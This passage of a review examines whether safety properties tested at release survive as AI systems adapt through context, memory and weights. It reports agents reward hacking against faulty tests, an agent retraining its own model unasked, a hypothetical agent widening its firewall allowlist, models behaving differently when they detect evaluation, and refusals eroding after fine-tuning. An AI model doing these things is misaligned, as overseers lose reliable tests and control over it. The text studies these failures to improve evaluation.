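Here the acceptance rule acts as the guard and the target model as the interpreter. The guarantee depends on the exact rule. *Margins, Not Windows* (Urbán, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) loosens it by accepting a mismatched token if its probability under the target model is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. This raised throughput by up to 56% over a leading method but kept only 94–96% of the target model's accuracy on average. With the looser rule, the text depends partly on what the draft model proposes, so further training of the draft model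 could change the accuracy again, although the limit on how unlikely an accepted token may be would still hold.

### Learning is meant to change the answers

A draft model is used to save time, whereas most learning is meant to change what a system does. *Learning at the Knowledge Level* (Dietterich, 1986) separates these two purposes. LEX, a program that solved integrals, learned from practice which rules of integration to try first. With unlimited time it could have solved the same problems without practice, so learning affected only its speed. AQ11 inferred rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases from 290 examples of diseased plants. The rules did not follow logically from the examples, and other rules would have fitted the same plants. Dietterich calls this an unjustified inductive leap and doubts that a general theory of such learning will be easy to find.

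New knowledge need not make a system's behavior unpredictable. MRS, a database that draws logical conclusions, could not tell whether Homer was mortal until a user entered the fact that Homer was a man. It could then conclude that he was mortal from its rule that all men are mortal. Anyone with the list of facts and rules could have worked out the new answer in advance. A note in CodeBot's memory resembles a fact added to MRS, except that no rule of logic determines how the model will use it. For example, a note that a team likes short answers might also lead CodeBot to leave out security warnings.

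As with LEX, the right answers for a JIT compiler are fixed before the run. The source program determines them, and a correctness proof compares the generated code with that program. An adapting AI system has no source program to compare with. The January checkpoint cannot fill this role, because a CodeBot that always matched its January behaviour would have learned nothing. Engineers can still try to prove a narrower property that the system should have both before and after it learns. SafeJIT's theorem, for example, rules out crashes without reference to what a JavaScript program means.

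### Checks and fallbacks are weaker

SafeJIT can check a value's tag in only a few instructions, and the result is exact for the same value that the next operation will use.

No comparable check exists for whether CodeBot is still honest. Evaluators can ask test questions or have another model review CodeBot's replies, but both methods can give wrong results. Test questions are also informative only if CodeBot behaves the same way on other questions. Barez points out that a learning system might learn to recognise the formal style of evaluations and act more cautiously during them.

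Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, might eventually provide a better check. Barez suggests that if researchers knew which internal features (perhaps 50) produce refusals, they could check after every update that those features were still present. Current methods describe a fixed model, and researchers have no mature way to track features as a model learns. They would also have to show that these features are enough to make a model refuse.

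The fallback differs too. When a guard fails in SafeJIT, the interpreter continues the same computation. Suppose CodeBot starts approving unsafe code in March, and its developer restores the January version. This removes the fault, but it also removes what CodeBot has learned about the team's conventions, and any unsafe code it has already merged stays in the product. If the developer restores only the weights, CodeBot will run with January's weights and March's notes, a combination nobody has tested.

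A note such as "Skip the integration tests, the test server is down" may be good advice on the day someone writes it and dangerous two months later. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that preserving content does not by itself keep it safe to reuse. The survey also concludes that any claim of recovery must state what the recovery covers. For CodeBot, the claim would have to specify whether that includes the weights, the notes and the code already merged.

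### Fixed weights as an interpreter

For a chatbot whose weights never change, it may be better to compare the weights to an interpreter and the context to the program it runs. A conversation then lengthens the program without compiling anything. Testing the model with an empty context is like trying a Python interpreter on a few scripts. The tests may show that the interpreter works, but a working interpreter will also run a harmful script.

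In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) constructed a single transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, and proved that it can compute any computable function if given the right prompt. The prompt lists simple instructions, such as moving along a tape or writing a 0 or 1. The transformer carries them out and records each step in its output, from which it reconstructs the current state of the computation.

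The construction assumes exact arithmetic and as many output steps as the computation needs. Qiu and colleagues also designed the weights for this purpose, so a trained model may lack the ability. But their result shows that fixing the weights does not by itself limit what a system can compute.

A change of context can even be rewritten as a change of weights. Suppose the context changes the vector that enters part of a transformer from z to z_C. Multiplying z_C by the weight matrix W gives the same result as multiplying the original z by

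W + W(z_C − z)zᵀ / ‖z‖²

because zᵀz equals ‖z‖². *Learning without training* (2025) uses this kind of equivalence to describe context as an implicit weight update, one that the computer never actually performs. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the result to modern designs. They removed the prompt from Gemma 3, a Google model, and patched its weights instead. The patched model's output probabilities matched those of the original almost perfectly.

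Goldwaser and colleagues had to compute a new patch for each token, so these patches do not last as the changes from training do. Changes to context and changes to weights still differ in how long they last and how easily someone can undo them. But evaluators cannot assume that a change in context has a small effect just because the weights stayed the same.

The interpreter comparison is also imperfect, because Python has a published definition of what each program should do and nobody has such a definition for prompts.

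### The condition for a property to persist

Whether an AI system is more like a compiler or an interpreter, a lasting certificate has to cover states that nobody has tested. Mathematical induction can provide this. Let z₀ be the released state. Let e be a permitted experience, such as a message, a tool's result or a user's rating, and let U(z, e) be the state that the update rule produces from z and e. A property P certified at release persists if:

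1. P holds of z₀.
2. For every state z with P and every permitted experience e, P holds of U(z, e).

P then holds after the first update, therefore after the second, and so on for any number of updates. The product must enforce the limits on what is "permitted". For example, if a certificate covers only conversations of up to 50 turns, some part of the product must end each conversation by turn 50.

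A property can hold in every state that a system will reach and still fail the second requirement. For example, a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 2 at each step never reaches 7, but "is not 7" fails the requirement because 5 has the property and 5 + 2 does not. The solution is to prove the stronger property "is even", which holds at the start, remains true after every step and implies "is not 7". SafeJIT's proof likewise needs detailed invariants about values and pointers to show that the engine never crashes.

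The property "refuses the 1,000 test requests" is like the property "is not 7". To show that CodeBot will keep refusing those requests, we would have to find a property of its state that guarantees refusal and prove that every update preserves it. As Barez notes, nothing isolates the weights responsible for safe behaviour from those responsible for other skills, so training that improves CodeBot's programming can also affect its refusals.

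Even if each update is very likely to preserve P, a long series of updates may not. A product that is updated every two hours gets 4,380 updates a year. If each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking P, the chance that all of them preserve it is only about 1%.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that a certificate can last only if the system has stopped changing what it computes. The paper models self-modification as a computable function Φ that turns one program into the next. It applies Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, a non-trivial question about what the program computes. It concludes that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next version will keep the safety status of the current one.

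One of those conditions is that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. An update rule that meets the induction requirement never does this, so the theorem does not apply to it, and Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion is too strong. The theorem does rule out a universal checker for systems under a Φ that meets its conditions. Rice's theorem also rules one out for ordinary programs, but Ebner could still prove that one particular engine never crashes. Developers who want a lasting certificate similarly have to design an update rule that makes a proof possible.

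### Four classes of property

The table applies the condition to each kind of adaptation. The first row assumes that the system cannot alter the limit.

| Property certified at release | Context changes | Stored memory changes | Weights change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit enforced outside the learning part | Persists | Persists | Persists |
| Property proved for all permitted states | Persists if the proof covers all permitted contexts | Persists if it covers all permitted memories | Persists if it covers all permitted weights |
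| Average behaviour on a test distribution | Persists only while sessions resemble those tested | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Absence of a capability | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |

#### Limits enforced outside the learning part

Suppose CodeBot runs on a machine whose firewall blocks every connection except those to one code repository. The certified property is that the machine sends no data to any other address. Learning can change CodeBot's context, notes and weights, but the firewall doesn't use any of these to decide what to block, so every update preserves the property. Engineers have to verify the firewall and its settings, but they don't need to understand the model.

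A limit restricts only the actions it covers, so CodeBot could still put a security hole in the code it sends to the permitted repository.

The guarantee also disappears if CodeBot can change the limit. For example, the firewall might read its list of allowed addresses from a file in the project folder, which CodeBot can edit. Suppose a build fails because it needs a package from another server. CodeBot adds that server to the list, the build succeeds, and CodeBot saves a note to do the same next time. The firewall still enforces the list correctly, but the machine can now send data to an address that the certificate excluded. The list has become part of the system's state, so engineers would have to prove that no update can add a forbidden address to it.

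*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes an agent with a frozen base model and an editable "harness", the software around the model. The harness contains the agent's tool definitions and its limits on how many steps it may take, so those limits can change too. A controller outside the agent must approve changes to the harness, and a certificate would have to depend on this controller.

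The update rule may also change. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that parts of the rule can belong to the state it updates. A proof about the January rule applies only until an update replaces that rule, unless the proof also covers every possible replacement. SafeJIT avoids this problem because its generated code can't rewrite itself.

A system can get around a limit through people. If CodeBot cannot edit the list of addresses, it can ask a developer to add one, and a developer who has approved twenty reasonable requests may not read the next. The certificate remains valid only if nobody is allowed to change the list or someone checks each change against the original property.

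#### Properties proved for all permitted states

Engineers can also define a set of permitted states, prove that they all have the property, and prevent updates from leaving the set. For example, a small model might control a valve by computing y = θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ from sensor readings between −1 and 1. If the absolute values of the weights θᵢ add up to at most 1, y also lies between −1 and 1. After each update, the software checks that sum and, if it exceeds 1, divides every weight by it. The model can then learn from any data, even an attacker's, without pushing y outside the range, though it may still learn a bad setting within it.

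Speculative decoding belongs in this class because its proof covers any draft model. The target model must stay fixed, because a new target would change the distribution the system is supposed to reproduce.

A proof covers only the parts of the state it takes into account, so one that covers every permitted set of weights but assumes an empty context would not apply to a long conversation. Computing a safe region of weights is also much harder for a neural network than for the valve model.

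#### Average behaviour on a test distribution

Suppose 95% of CodeBot's suggestions work on a random sample of January's tasks. Refusal rates are averages of the same kind. Let R(z, D) be the failure rate of state z on tasks from distribution D. If learning changes the state to z′ and the tasks change to D′, then:

R(z′, D′) − R(z, D) = [R(z′, D) − R(z, D)] + [R(z′, D′) − R(z′, D)]

The first bracket gives the effect of learning, and the second gives the effect of the new tasks. An ordinary update rule limits neither.

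The system can help cause the change in tasks. If CodeBot becomes good at database code, developers may start bringing it harder database problems. Sengupta draws on the theory of performative prediction, which studies models whose use changes the data they are judged on. One of its theorems shows that repeated retraining settles down if changes to the model have a small enough effect on the data. But the theorem assumes a strongly convex loss (roughly, a bowl-shaped error surface with a single lowest point), which neural networks generally don't have. A system could also settle into bad behaviour.

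Sengupta adds that when a theorem's assumptions fail, the certificate is void but the conclusion may still be true. CodeBot may well have a 95% success rate in December, even though the January test can't guarantee it.

Evaluators can do better when only the context changes and the system stores no memory between sessions, because every session then starts from the released state. They can sample whole sessions instead of single requests and estimate the system's average behavior across them. The estimate remains useful as long as real sessions resemble the sample.

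#### Absence of a capability

Even at release, evaluators can't easily establish that a system lacks a capability. If CodeBot fails to write a working exploit in 1,000 attempts, a better prompt may still produce one, so evaluators may not know whether z₀ lacks the capability.

The second requirement fails because learning can add capabilities at every level. A user can paste an expert's instructions into the context, stored notes can preserve what worked in earlier attempts, and training on security work can change the weights. Keeping exploits out of the training data would not necessarily help. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite evidence that including code in a model's original training improves its reasoning in ordinary language, so practicing one skill can develop another. The construction by Qiu and colleagues also shows why fixing the weights is not enough to rule out a capability.

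Developers can sometimes certify a limit imposed from outside the system instead. Pacchiardi and colleagues use the term *affordances* for the tools and permissions that allow a system to act, and treat them separately from capabilities. If CodeBot has no network access, it can't attack a remote server directly, however much it learns about exploits. But it could still write an exploit for a user to run from another machine.

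## How adaptation has changed properties that were tested

Since 2025, researchers have run many experiments on whether refusals, honesty and other tested properties persist as a system adapts. They have mostly found declines, though not in every model or with every kind of memory.

To separate the effect of learning from the effect of new tasks, researchers have to give the adapted system and an unadapted copy the same test questions. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, an energy company then approaching collapse. Unsafe replies accumulated as the assistant's memory grew, but they also accumulated for a copy without memory, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

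### Long conversations

Refusals can weaken within a single conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) describes experiments in which an adversarial "shadow user" kept talking to models that had refused a harmful request. The models replied safely almost every time at first, but only about 45% of the time 11 turns in. The decline began around the third or fourth turn and occurred in every model tested.

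The shadow user's latest message does not fully explain this, because for long stretches late in the longest conversations, about half or more of the shadow user's messages were harmless, yet the models' replies did not become correspondingly safer. The earlier turns probably contributed, although the experiment does not show that they were the only cause. A test that sends each harmful request once measures only the first turn.

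Context length can also change a model's behavior when the user applies no pressure. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested agents whose contexts contained large amounts of padding. Performance had fallen sharply by the time contexts reached about 100,000 tokens, even in models that accept more than a million. Refusal rates shifted unpredictably, and some models refused significantly more often. The researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of these refusals. A model might turn down a harmful request only because it has lost track of its task, so a higher refusal rate is not necessarily an improvement.

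### Agents that saw a cheat succeed

Other agents can supply the context too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that each came with a faulty test. The test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code aimed at particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could cheat by making its program return the expected wrong answer. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

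Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file, which showed each teammate's code and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose file contained only honest work. The weights and the rule against cheating stayed the same throughout.

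Part of the effect did not require a teammate. Of 68 lone agents that had an empty file but read one sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 cheated. Among team agents with an empty file and no such sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

The label on the cheat also affected how often agents copied it. They copied an accepted cheat 96% of the time, but 68% of the time if a further line reported that an audit had reversed the acceptance. When an AI reviewer immediately rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one still cheated. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, so even a rejected cheat showed agents a way to pass it.

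Clearing the context undid most of the change. When agents moved on to a new problem with an empty file in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again​st 32% of those whose first file had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Although nobody labelled any code as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

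After seeing an accepted cheat, all five OpenAI models and both small open models cheated more, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. However, Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Vaid also used only programming problems and planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the 94% is not an estimate of how often deployed agents cheat. Still, the 7% cheating rate of gpt-5.6-luna when tested alone would have been a poor predictor of how it behaves in a team.

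### Stored memory

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term *misevolution* for harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself. One agent in the study, built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds fixing ordinary software problems and recorded the strategies it learned. When the researchers then asked it for malicious code, it refused 99.4% of the requests without those strategies in its context and 54.4% with them.

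The rate of successful attacks rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent did not refuse, but the attack did not meet the benchmark's standard for success, so the size of the decline depends on which measure an evaluator uses. Adding an instruction to treat memories as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate back to only 66.9%.

An agent can also learn a harmful shortcut from its memory. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test queries after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed, so a test at round 50 would have given no warning. According to the logs, the agent had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had then begun to associate refunds with high ratings.

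These results leave open whether the stored lessons cause the damage or whether any longer context would. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both explanations. The agents practised on harmless web and household tasks, stored lessons from them, and retrieved the three most relevant lessons at each step. All seven models then carried out more harmful tasks than before. For five of the models, the researchers also replaced the lessons with extra system instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful web tasks each model carried out.

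| Model | Before learning | With stored lessons | With longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Longer instructions alone made little difference, so the content of the lessons was mainly responsible. The lessons explained how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them. For example, instructions for lighting something can be dangerous in the next task even if they were harmless in the one that produced them. Agents that retrieved more lessons at a time behaved less safely. Zhao and colleagues saw no recovery in longer runs of around 800 steps.

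Al-Tawaha and colleagues measured how the risk grows with the amount stored. They simulated about 4,000 interactions each at a medical practice and a university office. After every 200 interactions, they saved a copy of the assistant's memory and tested each copy with the same 40 requests. The assistant could not write to its memory during a test, so testing did not change its contents. They counted an unsafe reply only if the assistant answered the same request safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item.

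The rate of such replies rose to between 30% and 50% with memory systems that search widely through old material, but stayed roughly flat, often between 10% and 20%, with a short-term memory that favours recent items. Shuffling the interactions changed the size of the effect for some systems but did not remove it, so the memory's contents mattered more than their order. The requests were chosen because they were prone to cause trouble, so the rates do not describe ordinary use. A random sample of requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

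An assistant's memory can combine accurate records into a false one. In one example, an assistant summarised two emails about severance pay, £15,000 for one employee and £25,000 for another, in its memory as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, which neither email mentioned.

The platform a model runs on also affects the result. Al-Tawaha and colleagues filled the memories of coding agents with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless developer notes and checked whether the agents exposed planted passwords and keys. GPT-5.4's exposure rate levelled off at 10% on the OpenClaw platform but reached 30% on SecLaw. They used only 20 tasks, so the exact difference is uncertain, but the rate rose with memory in all seven combinations of model and platform they tested.

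*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a perspective article, cautions that findings about memory do not show how common such failures are in deployed products. Researchers who select troublesome requests can show that a failure exists and what makes it more likely, but they would need a sample of real use to measure how often it happens.

### Instructions, tools and programs

Some agents also rewrite their own instructions and tools. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired self-modifying agents with frozen copies and gave both a series of personal-assistant tasks. The self-modifying agents completed more of the later tasks (47.2% versus 35.7%), but they broke a safety rule in 43.9% of 720 tests, while the frozen copies never did.

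The zero results from the method, because the researchers' software searched for tasks on which the adapted agent would fail and the frozen copy would not. Across all 3,435 attempts during the search, the adapted agents failed 1,105 times (32%) and the frozen copies 833 times (24%). In 242 of these attempts, only the frozen copy failed. Because these attempts were part of a search for failures, a random sample of tasks would probably show a smaller gap.

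Agents that changed their tools failed most often, in 55.8% of the selected tests, compared with 38.8% for agents that changed their instructions and 37.1% for agents that changed how their memory works. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only if the caller asked it to. Das and colleagues point out that such a fault can cause harm later even when the agent's reasoning at that moment looks harmless.

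Changing a system's workflow can be enough to change a property that was tested. Shao and colleagues let software optimise how several copies of a model cooperate on programming problems. The workflow it selected generated three answers and then combined them or chose among them. With this innocuous-looking workflow, the refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step favoured detailed answers, and for a malicious request the most detailed answer could also be the most harmful.

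An adapted program can also become unsafe without changing further. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite permission-checking programs to run more efficiently. The rewritten programs had to pass a full set of tests. One optimisation stored the result of a permission check and repeated the check only when the version number of the user's access token changed. The researchers then introduced permissions that depended on a grant held elsewhere. Revoking that grant cancelled the permission but did not change the version number, so the program kept using the stored result and acting without authority.

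Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 became unsafe under the new rules. The programs optimised by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to block permitted work instead, and those optimised by Qwen3 Coder remained correct. The original programs, which checked permission every time, also remained correct. The failure resembles the V8 flaw CVE-2021-30632, where a guard kept passing because it tested something other than the assumption that had become false.

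### Weights

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training the finished model further, usually on a fairly small set of examples. According to Das and colleagues' summary, Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described *emergent misalignment*, in which models fine-tuned on insecure code also misbehaved in areas unrelated to code.

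The way a model is trained to be safe affects how much of that safety remains after further training. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), researchers trained models to handle harmful requests safely and then fine-tuned them on 10,000 harmless instructions. Models trained to give natural replies suited to the request stayed safer than models trained to give a stock refusal. Two models that refuse equally often at release could therefore differ considerably in safety after the same update.

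In self-training, a model generates its own exercises and learns from attempting them. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) applied two such methods to three small models with roughly 1 to 4 billion weights each. At first the models refused 96–99% of harmful prompts. After 500 training steps they refused about 70–75%, with most of the drop in the first 200 steps.

Shao and colleagues found similar declines even when the exercises contained nothing explicitly harmful. After training, an agent that operates a computer stopped avoiding phishing sites. Additional safety training only partly reversed the declines. In one model, it raised the rate of safe replies from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the rate before the exercises.

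Training can also change what a model's good behaviour depends on. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The run used reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

The researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

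| Checkpoint | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later checkpoint's behaviour depended much more on what it had learned from the documents about the grader. Broken promises fell from 24% to 9% in the copies in the last column, so evaluators who tested only those copies would have concluded that honesty had improved. A model like this could pass an honesty test because it predicts that the test will reward honesty. The checkpoints had no safety training, so these figures do not describe a released model.

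Weights may even change in a system whose designers expected them to stay fixed. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes a coding agent that ran on the same model as the application it was maintaining. When the researchers asked the agent to correct the application's wrong answers, it retrained the shared model and deployed the new version, although nobody had told it to change the model. Agents were less likely to propose retraining when there was a clear way to fix the application itself.

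Irregular also showed that an agent's retraining could remove a refusal the model had learned, and the change affected every service that used the model. If a certificate depends on fixed weights, something outside the agent must therefore keep them fixed, such as permissions that prevent the agent from replacing the model.

### One-off fine-tuning and learning in use

In a typical fine-tuning experiment, researchers choose a dataset, train once, and compare the model before and after. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count such training as continual learning, but they treat its failures as analogues that make similar failures plausible in systems that learn from use.

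The analogy rules out a general guarantee because a single harmful update defeats the induction requirement. Fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, so a developer who trains the same way on similar examples cannot assume that harmless data will preserve them.

The analogy gives little information about how quickly a product would change. A product could change less than the model in the experiment if its developer made smaller updates, mixed in safety examples or discarded suspicious data. It could also change more. Shao and colleagues point out that people select the training data when they fine-tune a model, but have much less control over the data a self-evolving agent gets from its own activity. A one-off experiment also lacks the feedback loop between a product and its users.

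The self-training experiments come closer to learning during use, because the model keeps learning from its own output over hundreds of steps. But they were run in a laboratory without users, mostly on small models. The o3 checkpoints came from a commercial developer's training run, but that run took place before release. Evidence from live products is scarcer, and the clearest cases, such as reward hacking by Cursor's models and the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, involve updates that a company made centrally.

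The experiments on context and memory need less extrapolation, since people already use products that keep notes in files and search them. Their remaining artificial elements are mostly the simulated histories and the choice of test requests.

### Experience that made systems safer

The same mechanisms can improve safety. In one of Vaid's experiments, a team's record contained one cheat that nobody had labelled as accepted, and 61 of 80 agents then cheated. When an honest teammate posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 12 did. After two warnings, 2 did. A warning helped much less when the record showed the cheat as accepted. In another experiment, 82% of agents cheated after a warning in that case, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

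Zhao and colleagues tested memories of harmful tasks as well as harmless ones. Agents that stored examples of carrying out harmful tasks became less safe. Storing examples of refusing such tasks largely prevented this decline, even when the memory also contained examples of carrying them out. But the agents with stored refusals also completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they had started refusing too often. An evaluator who ran only the safety test would have recorded an improvement and missed the drop in harmless tasks completed.

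### Readable and bounded updates

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* is part of a sequence of posts on LessWrong, an online forum where much informal AI safety research appears. It distinguishes updates by how legible and how bounded they are. An update is *legible* if people can read what has changed, as they can with notes in a text file. Updates are *bounded* if they cannot move the agent arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that evaluators tested. Changes to the weights could in principle be legible too.

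The post gives several reasons for optimism about updates that are readable and bounded. Monitors could notice a worrying change in an agent's goals by reading its notes. Filters could examine what the agent has kept instead of everything it has seen, and operators could delete memories if the agent had drifted too far. For agents that update this way, behavioural tests before release might still be informative enough.

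*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also lists possible benefits of continued learning. Developers could make lasting corrections soon after an agent made a mistake in an unfamiliar situation. An honest agent that remembered its past actions could explain them better. These are predictions, and according to the post, a method that teaches skills well may not teach values as well.

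The experiments support the argument for deleting an agent's memories better than the argument for reading them. In Shao and colleagues' tests with hand-written memories, models chose unsafe shortcuts in 71.8% of cases on average, but in none when they had no memory. If the weights are fixed and there are no other lasting changes, deleting the memories returns the agent to its tested state.

Reading the memories would have helped less, because in these experiments they were already readable and safety still declined. A reviewer would have had few objections to a lesson on completing a web task or a summary of severance payments. The harm came later, when the agent used that text for a different request, which the reviewer would have had to foresee to catch the harm in advance.

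The evidence on limits is mixed. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' tests, the short-term memory restricted how much old material could reach a reply, and the rate of unsafe replies with this memory did not rise as the history grew. But limiting the amount of text does not by itself limit behaviour, since one sentence about acceptance was enough to make many of Vaid's agents cheat. A bound could support a certificate only if it limited the change in the tested property, not just the size of the memory.

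Some changes may be hard to find whatever form they take. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes *value systematization*, in which an agent comes to see its values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, an agent with several ordinary moral rules might decide that they all serve a single aim, then break one to pursue it. If agents share a memory, one agent's conclusion could spread to the others. This spread is easier to notice if the memory is kept in text files, but text files are also easier to copy than a model's weights, so an agent could pass on its habits without stealing the model.

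It is uncertain whether companies will keep to readable, bounded updates. According to the post, they are somewhat unlikely to offer the public agents whose updates are unbounded and opaque, especially if text memories are good enough for most office work. Competition from open models could change that, and the hardest research may require more than text. The post quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that an AI able to invent one new field after another would have to keep changing its weights, because a context window could not replace centuries of learning. In that case, according to the post, companies might keep such agents mostly in-house and regularly release snapshots, as often as they could test them thoroughly.

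## Testing adapted versions before release

Most researchers who found these declines let a system adapt in a laboratory and then tested the result. A developer can do the same before release by having evaluators run the update rule, produce states that users might reach months later, and test those as well as the state that ships. The evaluators can search for the worst state they can produce, or sample the states that ordinary use is likely to produce.

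### Training a model to do its worst

Searching for the worst state matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain. A company can withdraw an update to a hosted product, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025, but it can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the GPT-4o withdrawal with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

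Before releasing that model in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that developers of earlier open-weight models had reported how often the models refused harmful requests, a measure that applies only to the model as released. They imagined an attacker with skilled staff, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then played the attacker, training the model with OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods.

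The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of general ability. For biology, they also gave it a web browser and trained it on specialist questions and laboratory protocols in which another model had planted errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. They blocked websites that contained solutions.

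The training greatly improved scores on some biology tests. On a test requiring long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, human experts score about 20%. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored higher than the experts. The retrained version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, the gains were within the margin of error, and no version completed a task in the simulated networks without hints. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

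OpenAI's threshold for concern is "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below this threshold. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. The two scored about the same on tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its safety advisory group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

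Such a study is also useful for systems that adapt in ordinary use. If a well-funded team trying to make a model dangerous cannot give it a certain skill, months of ordinary requests probably won't either. But this reasoning applies only to capabilities. The same team removed nearly all of the model's refusals, and that worst case doesn't show how fast refusals would fade in ordinary use.

### Why the worst case may be worse

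Let C(z) be a system's score on a capability test in state z. Let R be the set of states that an attacker could reach, and T the states that evaluators produced and tested. Because T is part of R,

max C(z) over T ≤ max C(z) over R

The study measures the left side, so its result is a lower bound on what adaptation could achieve. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) argues that tests that vary only the prompt also give a lower bound, and recommends modifying the weights and internal activations too. Evaluators can then test more kinds of changes, but they still can't try every dataset and training method.

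Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why they may have fallen short of the maximum. Their training sets were fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model simple tools, and they did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. A well-resourced attacker might manage that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but probably not when trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

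*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless describes such tests as providing "tighter upper bounds". That could be true in practice if the evaluators have better methods and data and more money than any attacker. But this assumption about attackers may stop being true, because the weights that OpenAI published in 2025 stay the same while methods for retraining them keep improving.

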